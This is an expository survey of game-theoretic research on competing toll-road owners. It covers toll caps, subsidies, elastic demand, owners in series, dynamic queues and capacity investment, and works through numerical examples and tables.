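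With latencies x and x + 1/2, these caps are 5/8 and 3/8. Traffic is the same as under the uniform cap of 1, but users' effective cost is 1.25 instead of 1.625. Correa and colleagues show that any tolls below the marginal-cost tolls also work as caps if they lead to the optimal traffic. Caps of 1/4 and 0 qualify and reduce the effective cost to 0.875, although the second owner then earns nothing.

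Santiago de Chile regulates its urban highways similarly, with a separate cap for each highway. Correa and colleagues count 12 operators there. Harks and colleagues object that regulators often aren't allowed to discriminate between firms, so they study a uniform cap. Link-specific caps also raise a fairness concern, because they can allow one owner to charge a toll and forbid another to charge anything. A uniform cap is less intrusive but no easier to calculate, because the regulator generally still has to know the latency of every link.

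In the journal version, Correa and colleagues add operating costs that rise with traffic and include the marginal operating cost in each link's cap. Owners still charge the caps, but some may lose money. Owners also charge the caps when they own several parallel links, where a higher toll on one link can only add traffic to the owner's other links. This result fails when one firm owns successive links of the same route. In an example from the conference version, a single firm owns a network in which a middle link connects two routes. The firm earns 1 by charging every cap, but 28/27 by making the middle link free, which draws drivers onto a path that crosses two of its tolled links instead of one.

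### Ceilings on a single seller, and subsidies

*Price Regulation and Network Spillovers* (2025) studies one seller whose markets affect each other, and finds that a price ceiling produces an efficient price only if it exactly equals that price. A limit on the weighted average price also fails in general, because the seller can cut a heavily weighted price and raise others. Toll caps need less precision when demand is fixed. With latencies x and x + 1/2, the regulator can set both link-specific caps too high by the same amount, up to 3/8, and traffic remains optimal, because it depends only on the difference between the tolls.

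A regulator could also pay the owners instead of restricting them. If firm i receives a subsidy σ_i for each user, the toll rule becomes t_i = (a_i + s_i)x_i − σ_i. A subsidy equal to the markup at the optimal traffic, s_i x_i*, lowers the toll to the marginal-cost toll. For latencies x and x + 1/2, the first owner receives 5/8 per user and the second 3/8, at a total cost of about 0.53. Paying only the first owner, at 1/4 per user, also produces the optimal split and costs about 0.16, but tolls are higher than when both owners are paid. A toll cap of 1 produces the same traffic without a subsidy.

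Research on subsidies in congested networks has mostly considered payments to users. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2021) compares a planner who can only charge users with one who can only pay them. When both face the same limit relative to travel time, subsidies have the better worst-case guarantee. On Pigou's links, for example, suppose that no payment may exceed half the latency. A toll can raise the cost of the congested road only from x to 1.5x, so two thirds of the drivers still take it. A subsidy can halve the cost of the constant road, which gives the optimal even split. The ranking can reverse when users differ in how strongly they respond to money, because large enough tolls can overcome such differences and no subsidy can.

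On larger networks, a cap also affects how hard it is to compute the tolls. Anjos and Neto (2026), in *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs*, compute the tolls that maximize a single authority's revenue on test networks based on Sioux Falls and eastern Massachusetts. The upper limit on tolls strongly affected computing time, and the hardest cases arose when they removed the regulatory cap.

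## Elastic demand, roads in series and traffic that changes over time

The results so far assume that users either all value a trip equally or travel regardless of the toll and delay, that each route has one owner, and that traffic flows at a constant rate. When one of these assumptions changes, some of the conclusions still hold and others fail badly.

### When users value trips differently

When users differ in what a trip is worth to them, almost any toll increase makes some of them stay at home. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler (2007), in *A Network Pricing Game for Selfish Traffic*, added this effect to the toll game on parallel links. Let u(q) be the value of a trip to the user at position q, with users ordered from highest value to lowest. Users whose value exceeds the effective cost K travel and the rest stay at home, so K = u(q) when q units travel. Surplus is the total value of the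 trips made, which is the area under u up to q, minus total travel time.

Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler assume that demand falls along a concave curve as the cost of travel rises. They prove, according to Correa and colleagues, that a pure equilibrium always exists for linear latencies and that surplus is at least a constant fraction of the optimum.

The toll rule needs only a small change. Suppose that u(q) = V − βq, where V is the highest value any user puts on a trip. Musacchio follows the effects of a toll cut that lowers K by a small amount h. Each rival link j loses h/a_j of its traffic, and h/β users who had stayed at home begin to travel. Firm i gains both groups, so it still charges t_i = (a_i + s_i)x_i, but now with

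s_i = 1/(1/β + Σ 1/a_j),

where the sum runs over the rival links in use. Staying at home thus has the same effect on the firm's toll as one more rival link, with slope β and no toll. This extra alternative lowers the markup on each link for any given traffic, and its effect disappears as β grows and demand becomes fixed.

### Too few trips and a bad split

When demand is elastic, tolls can still divide traffic badly, and they can also prevent trips whose value exceeds the total latency they add. Both inefficiencies occur on Pigou's links, with latencies x and 1, when u(q) = 5 − q.

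Firm 1 competes with a link that never congests, so s_1 = 0 and t_1 = x_1. For firm 2, s_2 = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, so t_2 = x_2/2. Both effective costs must equal the value of the last trip:

2x_1 = 1 + x_2/2 = 5 − x_1 − x_2.

The solution is x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 2, with a toll of 1 on each link and an effective cost of 2. At the optimum, four units travel, because the constant link carries any number of users at a cost of 1 and four units of users value a trip at 1 or more. Of these, half a unit takes the congested link.

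Comparing the equilibrium with the best split of the same three units of traffic separates the two losses. Surplus is 7.50 at equilibrium, 7.75 with the best split of three units, and 8.25 at the optimum. The bad split therefore reduces surplus by 0.25, and the missing trips reduce it by another 0.50. The users who stay at home but would travel at the optimum value their trips at between 1 and 2, so each would have gained 0.5 on average.

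| | Tolls | Traffic on links 1 and 2 | Loss from the split | Loss from too few trips | Surplus | Surplus ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 8.25 | 1 |
| No tolls | 0 and 0 | 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 8.00 | 0.97 |
| Competing owners | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 0.91 |
| One owner of both links | 2.5 and 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 6.25 | 0.76 |

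The two competing owners happen to charge equal tolls, so the congested link carries as much traffic as it does without tolls, and the tolls reduce traffic only on the other link. A single owner still divides traffic efficiently between the links but produces the lowest surplus of the four cases. Replacing that owner with two competitors raises surplus by a fifth. Competition could not raise surplus when all users had the same reservation value, because the monopolist was then efficient.

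### The bound of two thirds

In *Price Competition with Elastic Traffic*, Ozdaglar (2008) proves that the surplus ratio in a pure equilibrium is at least 2/3 when users' utility functions are concave and have concave first derivatives. In the notation used here, u must be decreasing and concave in q. The bound is the same for links without free-flow times, and it is tight even with arbitrarily many routes and owners. With a common reservation value, the bound was 2√2 − 2 in general and 5/6 for links without free-flow times.

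The worst case can occur with only one owner and a road that never congests. If u(q) = 2 − q, the owner charges 1 and serves one unit of traffic, for a surplus of 1.5. The optimum is a free road with a surplus of 2, so the ratio is 3/4. If every value above 1 is then lowered to 1, the owner still charges 1 and serves the same users, but surplus falls by 0.5 both in equilibrium and at the optimum. The ratio becomes 1/1.5, or 2/3.

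Musacchio proves the bound by changing the demand curve in the same way, first replacing the part beyond the equilibrium traffic with the curve's tangent at that point. This leaves the equilibrium surplus unchanged, and it cannot reduce the optimal surplus because a concave curve never rises above its tangent. Flattening the curve before the equilibrium traffic then removes the same amount from both surpluses, which lowers the ratio further.

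If demand is convex, the straight line can lie below the curve, and the argument fails. The bound fails too, as an example in *Bertrand Competition in Networks* (Chawla and Roughgarden, 2008) shows. A single owner has a road without delays, and the number of users who value a trip at ℓ or more is 1/ℓ, for ℓ between 1 and L. Every toll in this range earns 1, and adding a few users who value the trip at L makes L the most profitable toll. Surplus is then about 1, compared with 1 + ln L on a free road. For L = 100 the ratio is 0.18. This road has no free-flow time, so the shape of demand matters on such roads too.

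Correa and colleagues show that their result for caps equal to the marginal-cost tolls also holds with elastic demand. On the two links above, these caps are 0.5 and 0. The regulator can no longer raise both caps slightly without affecting traffic, as it could under fixed demand, because any cap above zero on the constant link lets its owner drive away users who should travel. It also cannot help users by choosing lower tolls that produce the same traffic, because as long as some people stay at home at the optimum, the effective cost must equal the value of the last trip.

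### Several owners on one route

Different sections of a long road may have different owners, and data usually cross several networks. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2007), in *Competition in Parallel-Serial Networks*, study parallel paths that each consist of one or more links in series, with a separate owner for each link. Users pay every toll along their path, and all have the same reservation value R.

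Each owner on path i must cut its toll by (a_i + s_i)ε to attract a small amount ε of extra traffic, where a_i is now the sum of the slopes along the path and s_i is the combined slope of the rival paths. As long as the effective cost stays below R, each owner therefore charges (a_i + s_i)x_i, the same toll that a single owner of the whole path would charge for the same traffic. With m owners, users of the path pay a total toll of m(a_i + s_i)x_i.

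Economists call this double marginalisation. An owner who raises a toll drives traffic off the whole path, which reduces the revenue of the other owners along it. Since each owner ignores this loss, the total toll is higher than would be best even for the owners as a group.

The effect is easiest to see on a single path without rivals, with m links that each have latency x/m, and with R = 1. Traffic x is then 1 minus the sum of the tolls. Each owner's best toll equals x, so mx + x = 1 and x = 1/(m + 1). The optimal traffic is 1/2 for any m, and the ratio of equilibrium surplus to optimal surplus is 4m/(m + 1)².

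| Owners on the path | Total toll | Traffic | Combined profit | Surplus ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.083 | 0.33 |

A merger between owners on the same path therefore lowers the total toll, whereas a merger between owners of parallel links raised tolls.

### The bound of one half

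When there is another path, high tolls also send users the wrong way. In Acemoglu and Ozdaglar's main example, path 1 has m links that never congest, path 2 has one link with latency x/2, and R = 1. Everyone should take path 1. In equilibrium each owner on path 1 charges x_1/2, and the owner of path 2 charges x_2/2. Equal effective costs require m x_1/2 = x_2, so a share m/(m + 2) of the traffic takes path 2. Surplus is 1 − x_2²/2. It is 0.94 with one owner on path 1, 0.88 with two and 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 1/2 as m grows. (The paper gives 5/6 for one owner, but that is the value for a path 2 with latency 3x/2.)

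Acemoglu and Ozdaglar prove that surplus is never less than half the optimum, for any number of paths and owners, provided that three conditions hold:

- Latencies are convex and free-flow times are zero.
- Every owner's toll is its only best reply to the other tolls, which makes the equilibrium strict.
- Everyone travels in equilibrium.

For latencies of the form a_i x, an equilibrium that meets the last two conditions exists and is unique if R is high enough and at most one path never congests. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar's earlier conference paper, *Costs of Competition in General Networks* (2005), stated the bound for all pure equilibria with zero free-flow times. Their later examples show that the bound fails if any of the three conditions is missing.

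The single path in the table above violates the bound because most users do not travel. Its equilibrium is strict, but the surplus ratio approaches zero as the number of owners grows.

Without strictness, owners can fail to coordinate. Suppose that R = 1, path 1 has three links that never congest, and each of their owners charges 1. The total toll of 3 is more than any user will pay. No owner can attract traffic alone, since the other two tolls still add up to 2, so each owner's toll is a best reply. Only path 2 can then carry traffic. If its latency is 5x, its owner charges 1/2 and serves a tenth of the users, and surplus is 0.05 instead of 1. This is a subgame perfect equilibrium, but it isn't strict, because the owners on path 1 earn zero whatever they charge. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar note that it would also disappear if the owners could agree to lower their tolls together. However, requiring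 strictness also excludes the efficient Bertrand equilibrium on two parallel links that never congest.

With a positive free-flow time, even a strict equilibrium in which everyone travels can be arbitrarily inefficient. Let path 1 have 100 links that never congest, let path 2 have latency 0.085x + 0.85, and let R = 1 again. The owners on path 1 each charge 0.01, for a total of 1. About 88% of users take path 2, where travel time is 0.925, and the surplus ratio is 0.18. A single owner of path 1 would charge 0.85 and keep all the traffic, which is the optimal allocation.

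### More trouble on routes with several owners

Differences between users make coordination harder still. Chawla and Roughgarden replace delays with fixed capacities to separate the effect of pricing from that of congestion. Every equilibrium is efficient if users can still reach the destination when any single link is removed. If users must use two particular links in a row, the efficiency loss has no upper bound.

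In their example, a tenth of the users value the trip at 2 and the rest value it at 1. If both owners charge 1, only the first group travels, and the total value of trips is 0.2, compared with 1.1 if everyone travelled. To attract the other users, an owner would have to cut its toll to zero. Each owner's toll is its only best reply to the other's, so requiring a strict equilibrium doesn't rule this outcome out. Tolls of 1/2 each are also an equilibrium, with everyone travelling and far higher profits, but neither owner can bring it about alone.

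Affine latencies no longer guarantee an equilibrium when a network combines links in more complicated ways. Correa and colleagues give an example with two units of fixed demand. Travellers choose between a direct link with latency x and a route that starts with another link of latency x, then splits into two parallel links with latencies x and 2. Each of the four links has a different owner, and no equilibrium exists.

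This happens because the property that guaranteed equilibrium on parallel links is reversed. On parallel links, raising a toll could only bring more rival links into use, so the owner lost traffic faster. When the owner of the first link on the split route raises its toll, traffic on that route falls, and the constant link at the end of the route can drop out of use. The owner then loses a third of a unit of traffic for each unit of toll, instead of half a unit. At certain tolls on the other links, its profit has two equal peaks, at tolls of about 1.11 and 1.36, so a small change in the other tolls can make its best toll jump.

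### Concentrated capacity in the circuit analogy

The comparison with electrical circuits extends to roads in series, because the latency slopes along a path add up just as resistances in series do. *The Price of Anarchy in Parallel-Serial Competition with Elastic Demand* (Musacchio, 2009) uses this analogy to bound the inefficiency when latencies are linear. The bound depends on the share of the network's total conductance that belongs to the path with the most. Conductance is one divided by resistance, so it corresponds to the width of a road.

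The toll rule suggests why concentration matters. With fixed demand, an owner on a path with 90% of the total width charges ten times the path's marginal-cost toll, and each additional owner along the path charges the same toll.

### Price schedules instead of tolls

In a different pricing model, competition can remove the inefficiency entirely. *A New Look at Selfish Routing* (Papadimitriou and Valiant, 2010) models internet traffic, where networks rather than users choose the route. The owner of each link bears the cost of delay on it and decides where to send the traffic next. Owners post price schedules in which the price per unit can rise linearly with traffic. For latencies of the form a_i x, every equilibrium is optimal if each link that carries traffic at the optimum either ends at the destination or leads to at least two separate routes that also carry traffic.

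On parallel links, a single buyer at the origin divides the traffic. If the going price is c and an owner wants to carry exactly f units, it can post a price schedule that starts slightly below c and rises just steeply enough for the buyer to stop at f. Each owner can therefore carry the amount it prefers at this price, which is where one more unit would cost it c. That cost is 2a_i x_i on link i, and since it equals c on every link, it is the same on all of them, which is the condition for the social optimum.

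Owners have no markup because the buyer does not bear the delay. The alternative costs the buyer c per unit no matter how the traffic moves, as in Knight's case.

The equilibrium schedules are flat, but the option to post a rising one is essential. If owners can post only flat prices, an owner whose price differs from its rivals' prices gets all the traffic or none. The best equilibrium is then still optimal, but Papadimitriou and Valiant show that on n parallel links with latency x, the worst one can cost at least n − 2 times as much as the optimum.

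### Queues that build up over time

A Wardrop equilibrium describes a constant stream of traffic, whereas real queues grow and shrink. In the Vickrey bottleneck model, each road has a free-flow time and a capacity, and a queue forms when cars arrive faster than the capacity allows. Without tolls, each user's travel time is the same in every equilibrium, and every queue eventually either stays constant or grows at a constant rate. *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch, 2025) shows that both properties can fail when roads charge fixed tolls.

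In their first example, two roads lead from the origin to a junction, and a single road continues to the destination. The toll road to the junction takes no time and costs 2, and the free road takes 1 unit of time. Two units of traffic set out per unit of time, but the final road can handle only one, so a queue builds up there. Two very different patterns are equilibria:

- Everyone pays the toll. A user who leaves at time θ meets a queue of length θ, for a total cost of 2 + θ. On the free road, the user would spend 1 on driving and arrive when the queue is longer by 1, so the total would be the same.
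- Everyone takes the free road. The queue starts to form 1 unit of time later, and a user who leaves at time θ has a total cost of 1 + θ. Paying the toll would never reduce this cost.

The toll road can therefore carry all the traffic or none at the same toll, and every user is better off by 1 when it carries none. Tolls make this possible because a driver who pays can overtake others who set out earlier on the slow road.

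Subgame perfection would therefore depend on which pattern the traffic rule selects, as it did with ties between roads of constant latency. A tiny toll cut removed the ambiguity there and might do so here. At a toll of 1.9, users who leave after time 1 would gain by paying, so the pattern in which everyone takes the free road is no longer an equilibrium. But the general argument for toll cuts relied on the fact that a lower toll never reduces a link's traffic in a Wardrop equilibrium, and one would have to prove the same for queues.

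The ambiguity in user costs again requires roads in series. If every road runs directly from the origin to the destination, drivers meet no further queue after leaving the road, so a toll affects their choices exactly as extra free-flow time would, and the uniqueness result for roads without tolls applies.

Rosner and colleagues also describe a network in which traffic never settles. The inflow to the toll road starts at 1.5, falls to 1.2 and then to about 1.07, and keeps approaching 1 without reaching it. An owner's revenue therefore depends on when it is measured, so the toll game would need a time horizon or a long-run average. In this example the choice matters little after the first few steps, because the inflow converges quickly. They provide a linear program that computes a steady state, but traffic that starts on empty roads need not reach it.

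A planner who can vary tolls over time has much more control. *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (Graf, Harks and Schwarz, 2026) studies which traffic patterns such tolls can support when users may value time differently. If all traffic has the same destination, free-flow times are positive and users weigh travel time against money, tolls can support any pattern of finite duration in which no traffic leaves the destination after arriving. The desired pattern is then an equilibrium under those tolls, but the same tolls may also have other equilibria.

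## When firms choose capacity as well as tolls

A firm that builds a road decides how wide to make it, and a wider road has a smaller latency slope a_i. The usual model gives link i the latency x_i/z_i + b_i, so a_i = 1/z_i. The literature calls z_i the link's capacity, although traffic can exceed it, with only an increase in delay. Each unit of capacity costs γ_i to build, so firm i's profit is t_i x_i − γ_i z_i.

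### The incentive to stay congested

As shown earlier, an owner with one rival can earn more from a narrower road when demand is fixed. The derivative of firm 1's toll revenue, t_1²/A, with respect to its own slope is

2t_1/(3A) − t_1²/A² = x_1(2/3 − x_1).

Narrowing the road therefore pays as long as the firm carries less than two thirds of the traffic. Such a firm would turn down extra capacity even if it were free. In the following cases road 2 has latency x, and only the slope of road 1 changes:

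| Slope of road 1 | Tolls on roads 1 and 2 | Firm 1's traffic | Firm 1's revenue | Firm 2's revenue | Users' effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 and 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 and 1.67 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 2.00 and 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 3.60 |

The gain comes entirely from firm 2's response. If firm 2 kept its toll at 1, firm 1 could earn at most 1/(1 + a_1), so doubling a_1 from 1 to 2 would cut its revenue from 0.50 to 0.33. Because firm 2 raises its toll to 1.67, firm 1 earns 0.59 instead.

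When demand is fixed and two firms build their roads before setting tolls, no pair of capacities is an equilibrium. At least one firm always carries less than two thirds of the traffic, and that firm can gain by building a narrower road.

A reservation value R sets a limit, because tolls have to fall once the effective cost reaches R. On two roads with latency ax and equal tolls, each firm's revenue is a/2 until the slope a reaches 2R/3, and then falls, at first as R/2 − a/4. According to De Borger and Van Dender, André de Palma and Luc Leruth studied this game in 1989 with users who make either one trip or none. The firms in their model restrict capacity until users have no surplus left.

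### Capacity first, tolls second

De Borger and Van Dender solve the two-stage game for linear demand and no free-flow times. Their benchmark is the capacity a planner would choose. If a road of capacity z carries x units of traffic, the total cost of travel time and construction is x²/z + γz, which is lowest at z = x/√γ. Travel time is then √γ for any x. The marginal-cost toll is also √γ, and its revenue exactly covers the cost of construction.

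A monopolist also chooses this travel time, for the same reason that it divides traffic efficiently between existing roads. Although it serves too few users, the level of congestion they face is efficient.

Two competing firms build roads that are too congested. When one of them adds capacity, the other cuts its toll and takes back some of the users, so part of the benefit leaks away. The main numerical example has u(q) = 13.8 − 0.2q and γ = 1:

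| | Toll | Travel time | Total capacity | Trips | Surplus ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 1 |
| Two competing owners | 2.72 | 1.55 | 30.8 | 47.7 | 0.94 |
| One owner of both roads | 6.90 | 1.00 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 0.75 |

Competition still produces more surplus than monopoly because its lower tolls allow many more trips. Excess congestion accounts for 9 of the 22 units of surplus lost under competition, and missing trips account for the other 13.

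The distortion can be much larger when demand responds less to cost. In another of their examples, the optimal travel time is again 1, but the competing firms' users face a travel time of 5.67. The two firms together build less than a third of the monopolist's capacity but carry about 75% more traffic. Elastic demand thus weakens the firms' incentive to keep their links congested, as a reservation value does.

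Cheaper construction can leave both firms worse off. Halving γ in the main example cuts each firm's profit from 49.4 to 48.4, because both build more and the toll falls to 2.29. The same change would raise a monopolist's profit by a tenth. De Borger and Van Dender note that cheaper construction can raise competing firms' profits when capacity is expensive to begin with.

Identical firms can also end up with very different roads. A firm usually responds to a wider rival road by building less, since tolls will be lower. When capacity is cheap this response is so strong that the equilibrium with equal roads becomes unstable: if one firm builds slightly more, the two move further apart. At γ = 0.25 the stable outcome is:

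| | Capacity | Toll | Travel time | Traffic | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger road | 36.8 | 2.30 | 0.86 | 31.3 | 62.8 |
| Smaller road | 16.7 | 1.84 | 1.31 | 21.9 | 36.2 |

Both roads are slower than the optimal 0.5. If capacity becomes cheap enough, only one firm builds, and it charges the monopoly toll.

### Capacity and toll together

The incentive to stay congested disappears if firms choose capacity and toll at the same moment, because the rival's toll can no longer respond. Suppose firm i wants to carry x_i units of traffic. Its rivals' tolls and capacities then fix the effective cost K that it has to match, and its profit is

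(K − b_i)x_i − x_i²/z_i − γ_i z_i.

The last two terms are the planner's costs, so the firm chooses the same travel time as the planner, √γ_i. It still charges a markup because the toll rule is unchanged. In the main example, each firm charges 1.85, total traffic is 54.8 and the surplus ratio is 0.995. Each firm earns 23.2, less than half what it earns when firms choose capacity before tolls.

Xiao, Yang and Han (2007), in *Competition and efficiency of private toll roads*, studied private roads that compete in both toll and capacity. They found that tolls are higher and capacities lower than at the social optimum. The lower capacity need not mean excessive congestion, because roads with fewer users need less capacity. *The independence of volume-capacity ratio of private toll roads in general networks* (2011) extends their result on travel time beyond parallel links. It shows that, under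 common assumptions, a private road's ratio of traffic to capacity equals the socially optimal ratio and does not depend on a competitor's toll or capacity.

Verhoef and van den Berg (2012) confirm in *Is the travel time of private roads too short, too long, or just right?* that timing matters. Travel times are optimal if firms take each other's actions as given, but too long if firms set capacity before tolls. When firms build one after another, the early ones also try to limit the capacity of later entrants. This gives them a reason to build more if later firms respond to a wide road by building less.

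Johari, Weintraub and Van Roy (2010), in *Investment and Market Structure in Industries with Congestion*, give conditions for the simultaneous game to have an equilibrium and for that equilibrium to be unique. Their main results assume elastic demand and zero free-flow time. For latencies of the form x_i/z_i, the sum of travel and construction costs is 2√γ_i per user, whatever the traffic. A firm builds only if this sum is below the equilibrium effective cost. There is at most one equilibrium if the logarithm of demand is concave in the effective cost, as it is with linear demand. An equilibrium exists if latency is concave in traffic and the value of the last trip is concave in the number of trips. Linear latencies and linear demand meet both conditions.

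An equilibrium may not exist when latencies rise steeply. In one example, two identical firms face ten units of fixed demand, and each has latency x⁶/I, where I is its investment. In the only candidate equilibrium, each firm invests 280 and charges 671, for a profit of 3,075 each. But if one firm instead invested 20.5 and charged 1,367, its profit would rise to 3,222, even though it would serve fewer than a quarter of the users. If latency is instead (x/I)^q, with q at least 1, q + 1 identical firms are enough for an equilibrium, so two suffice in the linear case.

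When firms are identical, the only inefficiency is that too few people travel. Johari and colleagues report that Xiao and colleagues bound the loss at 15% of the optimal surplus for linear or exponential demand. Liu, Chen and Huang (2011) also derive bounds for the simultaneous game, and theirs depend only on the number of roads.

Differences between firms increase the loss. In an example from Johari and colleagues, users dislike being turned away by a busy service. The loss is 2% when both firms have a total cost of 0.77 per user. It rises to 15% when the second firm's cost is 1.1, because that firm still attracts customers. At a cost of 2, the second firm stays out, the first acts as a monopolist, and the loss is 25%.

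Free entry tends to attract too many firms, because a new firm counts the users it takes from others as a gain. For example, with fixed demand, γ = 1 and no free-flow times, each of n identical firms earns 1/(n(n − 1)) before any entry cost. If the entry cost is 0.04, five firms enter. The total cost of travel and construction is the same with two firms as with five, so the last three add only their entry costs. Johari and colleagues prove that this waste vanishes as the entry cost approaches zero.

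The markup would disappear if firms promised a travel time instead of a capacity. Each firm's rivals would then offer a fixed travel time, as in Knight's case. Johari and colleagues report that identical firms charge the perfectly competitive price under this arrangement.

### Fixed demand and toll caps

When demand is fixed, a firm may have no best reply, a problem that elastic demand avoids. If no rival has built anything, everyone has to use the firm's road however slow it is. The firm can then charge the highest toll allowed and always save more money by making its road narrower. The earlier existence proofs rely on a fixed-point theorem that requires best replies to exist.

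Harks and Schedel (2021), in *Stackelberg pricing games with congestion effects*, repair the proof for latencies a_i x_i/z_i + b_i when each firm has a toll cap. They use a weaker condition, based on strategies that guarantee a firm a certain profit even if the other firms change theirs slightly. The equilibrium is unique, except that a firm with no capacity can set any toll.

Their results show that a toll cap can do harm when firms also choose capacity. A firm at its cap cannot charge for the time it saves its users, so it builds less. For two identical firms with a = γ = 1 and b = 0, their formulas give:

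| Cap | Capacity per firm | Travel time | Users' effective cost | Cost ratio including construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.500 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.33 | 2.83 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 2.13 |

Lowering the toll cap slightly helps users, but lowering it a lot increases their delay by more than it reduces their tolls. When capacities were fixed, lowering the cap could only reduce users' effective cost.

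The cost ratio has no upper limit, even with two firms. Harks and Schedel prove this with an example in which firm 1 has a = γ = 1 and a cap of 1, while firm 2 has a = γ = M and a cap of M. In the best arrangement, only firm 1 builds a road, and the cost is 2. In equilibrium, firm 2 also builds one, and the effective cost exceeds 2M. Firm 1 can charge no more than 1, so the rest of the effective cost to its users is delay. At M = 10, road 1 carries 97% of the traffic, but its travel time is 19.5 instead of 1, and the cost ratio is 9.8.

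Higher caps do not solve the problem when firms differ. If a is 1 for both firms, γ is 1 for firm 1 and 100 for firm 2, and no cap binds, firm 2 still carries 35% of the traffic and the cost ratio is about 4.2. As with fixed slopes, an inferior road carries about a third of the users when everyone has to travel.

### Roads with a hard limit

Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar (2009), in *Price and Capacity Competition*, replace congestion with a strict limit. Link i causes no delay up to its capacity z_i and cannot carry more. One unit of users has a common reservation value R. Firms choose capacities before tolls.

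If total capacity is at most one, every firm can fill its link at a toll of R. If it exceeds one, the firms undercut each other and usually have to randomise their tolls, as in the earlier example of a road with limited capacity. In equilibrium, total capacity is exactly one, every toll is R, and users gain nothing. Surplus then depends only on which firms build the capacity.

Many divisions are possible. With two firms, firm 1's capacity can be anywhere in the range

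(R − γ_1)/(2R − γ_1) ≤ z_1 ≤ R/(2R − γ_2).

Below the lower limit, firm 1 would gain by building more, even if that started a toll war. Above the upper limit, firm 2 would gain in the same way. If both capacity costs are half of R, each firm's share can be anything from one third to two thirds.

The worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily inefficient. Suppose R = 1, γ_1 = 0.9 and γ_2 = 0.99. It is efficient for firm 1 to build all the capacity, which gives a surplus of 0.1. In one equilibrium, firm 1 builds only 1/11 of the capacity and the surplus falls to 0.018. More generally, if γ_1 = 1 − δ and γ_2 = 1 − δ², the ratio of the worst equilibrium surplus to the efficient surplus approaches zero as δ approaches zero.

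In the best equilibrium with N firms, the surplus ratio is at least 2(√N − 1)/(N − 1), and some cases reach this bound. For two firms it is 0.828, the same as the bound for toll competition on links with free-flow times. The two models also have matching worst cases. With R = 1, the better link has almost no cost and carries 70.7% of the users, while the rest use a link with a cost of 0.586 per user, which is delay in the toll model and construction in the capacity model.

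The bound falls to 0.67 with four firms and 0.5 with nine, and it approaches zero as N grows. Each high-cost firm can take a small share of the market, and together they crowd out the lowest-cost firm. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, with two firms, the best equilibrium is the only outcome if the low-cost firm builds first.

If firms choose capacity and toll together, no pure equilibrium exists. In such an equilibrium, total capacity would again have to be one and every toll R, because firms would cut spare capacity to save money and would expand if there were a shortage. But any firm could then build enough capacity for everyone, charge slightly less than R and take the whole market. This deviation fails when firms choose capacities first, because rivals see the large road and cut their tolls before users choose.

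This result differs from that of the congestion models, where simultaneous choice gives an equilibrium and the right travel times, because the rival's road responds differently when users leave it. In both models, a firm can widen its own road to serve everyone at a constant cost per user. In a congestion model, however, the rival's road becomes faster as users leave, so attracting each further user requires a larger toll cut. Below a hard limit, the rival's travel time is zero however many users leave, so a tiny toll cut attracts all of them. The rival's slope in the toll rule is therefore positive in a congestion model and zero below a hard limit.

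### Which timing fits real roads

Johari and colleagues developed their model for services such as wireless hotspots and cloud computing, where a firm can add equipment about as quickly as it changes a price. A road takes years to build, but its toll can change overnight, so the version in which firms choose capacity before tolls is more realistic for roads. That is also the version in which competition produces too much congestion.

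There is little direct evidence. De Borger and Van Dender mention real rivals, such as the San Francisco and Oakland airports and the ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam. However, they chose their numbers to give reasonable demand elasticities and did not fit them to any of these cases or others.

State Route 91 in California illustrates a toll road owner's interest in limiting a rival's capacity. In 1995 a private company opened tolled express lanes there beside free lanes, under a contract that restricted the state from adding capacity nearby. The clause became controversial as congestion grew, and in 2003 the Orange County Transportation Authority bought the lanes and ended the restriction. In the two-road model, the company would value such a clause because its revenue against a free road is (a_2 + D)²/(4A), which rises with the free road's slope a_2 as long as both roads carry traffic. But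 the free lanes had no profit-seeking owner, so the case does not test whether competing firms keep their own roads narrow.
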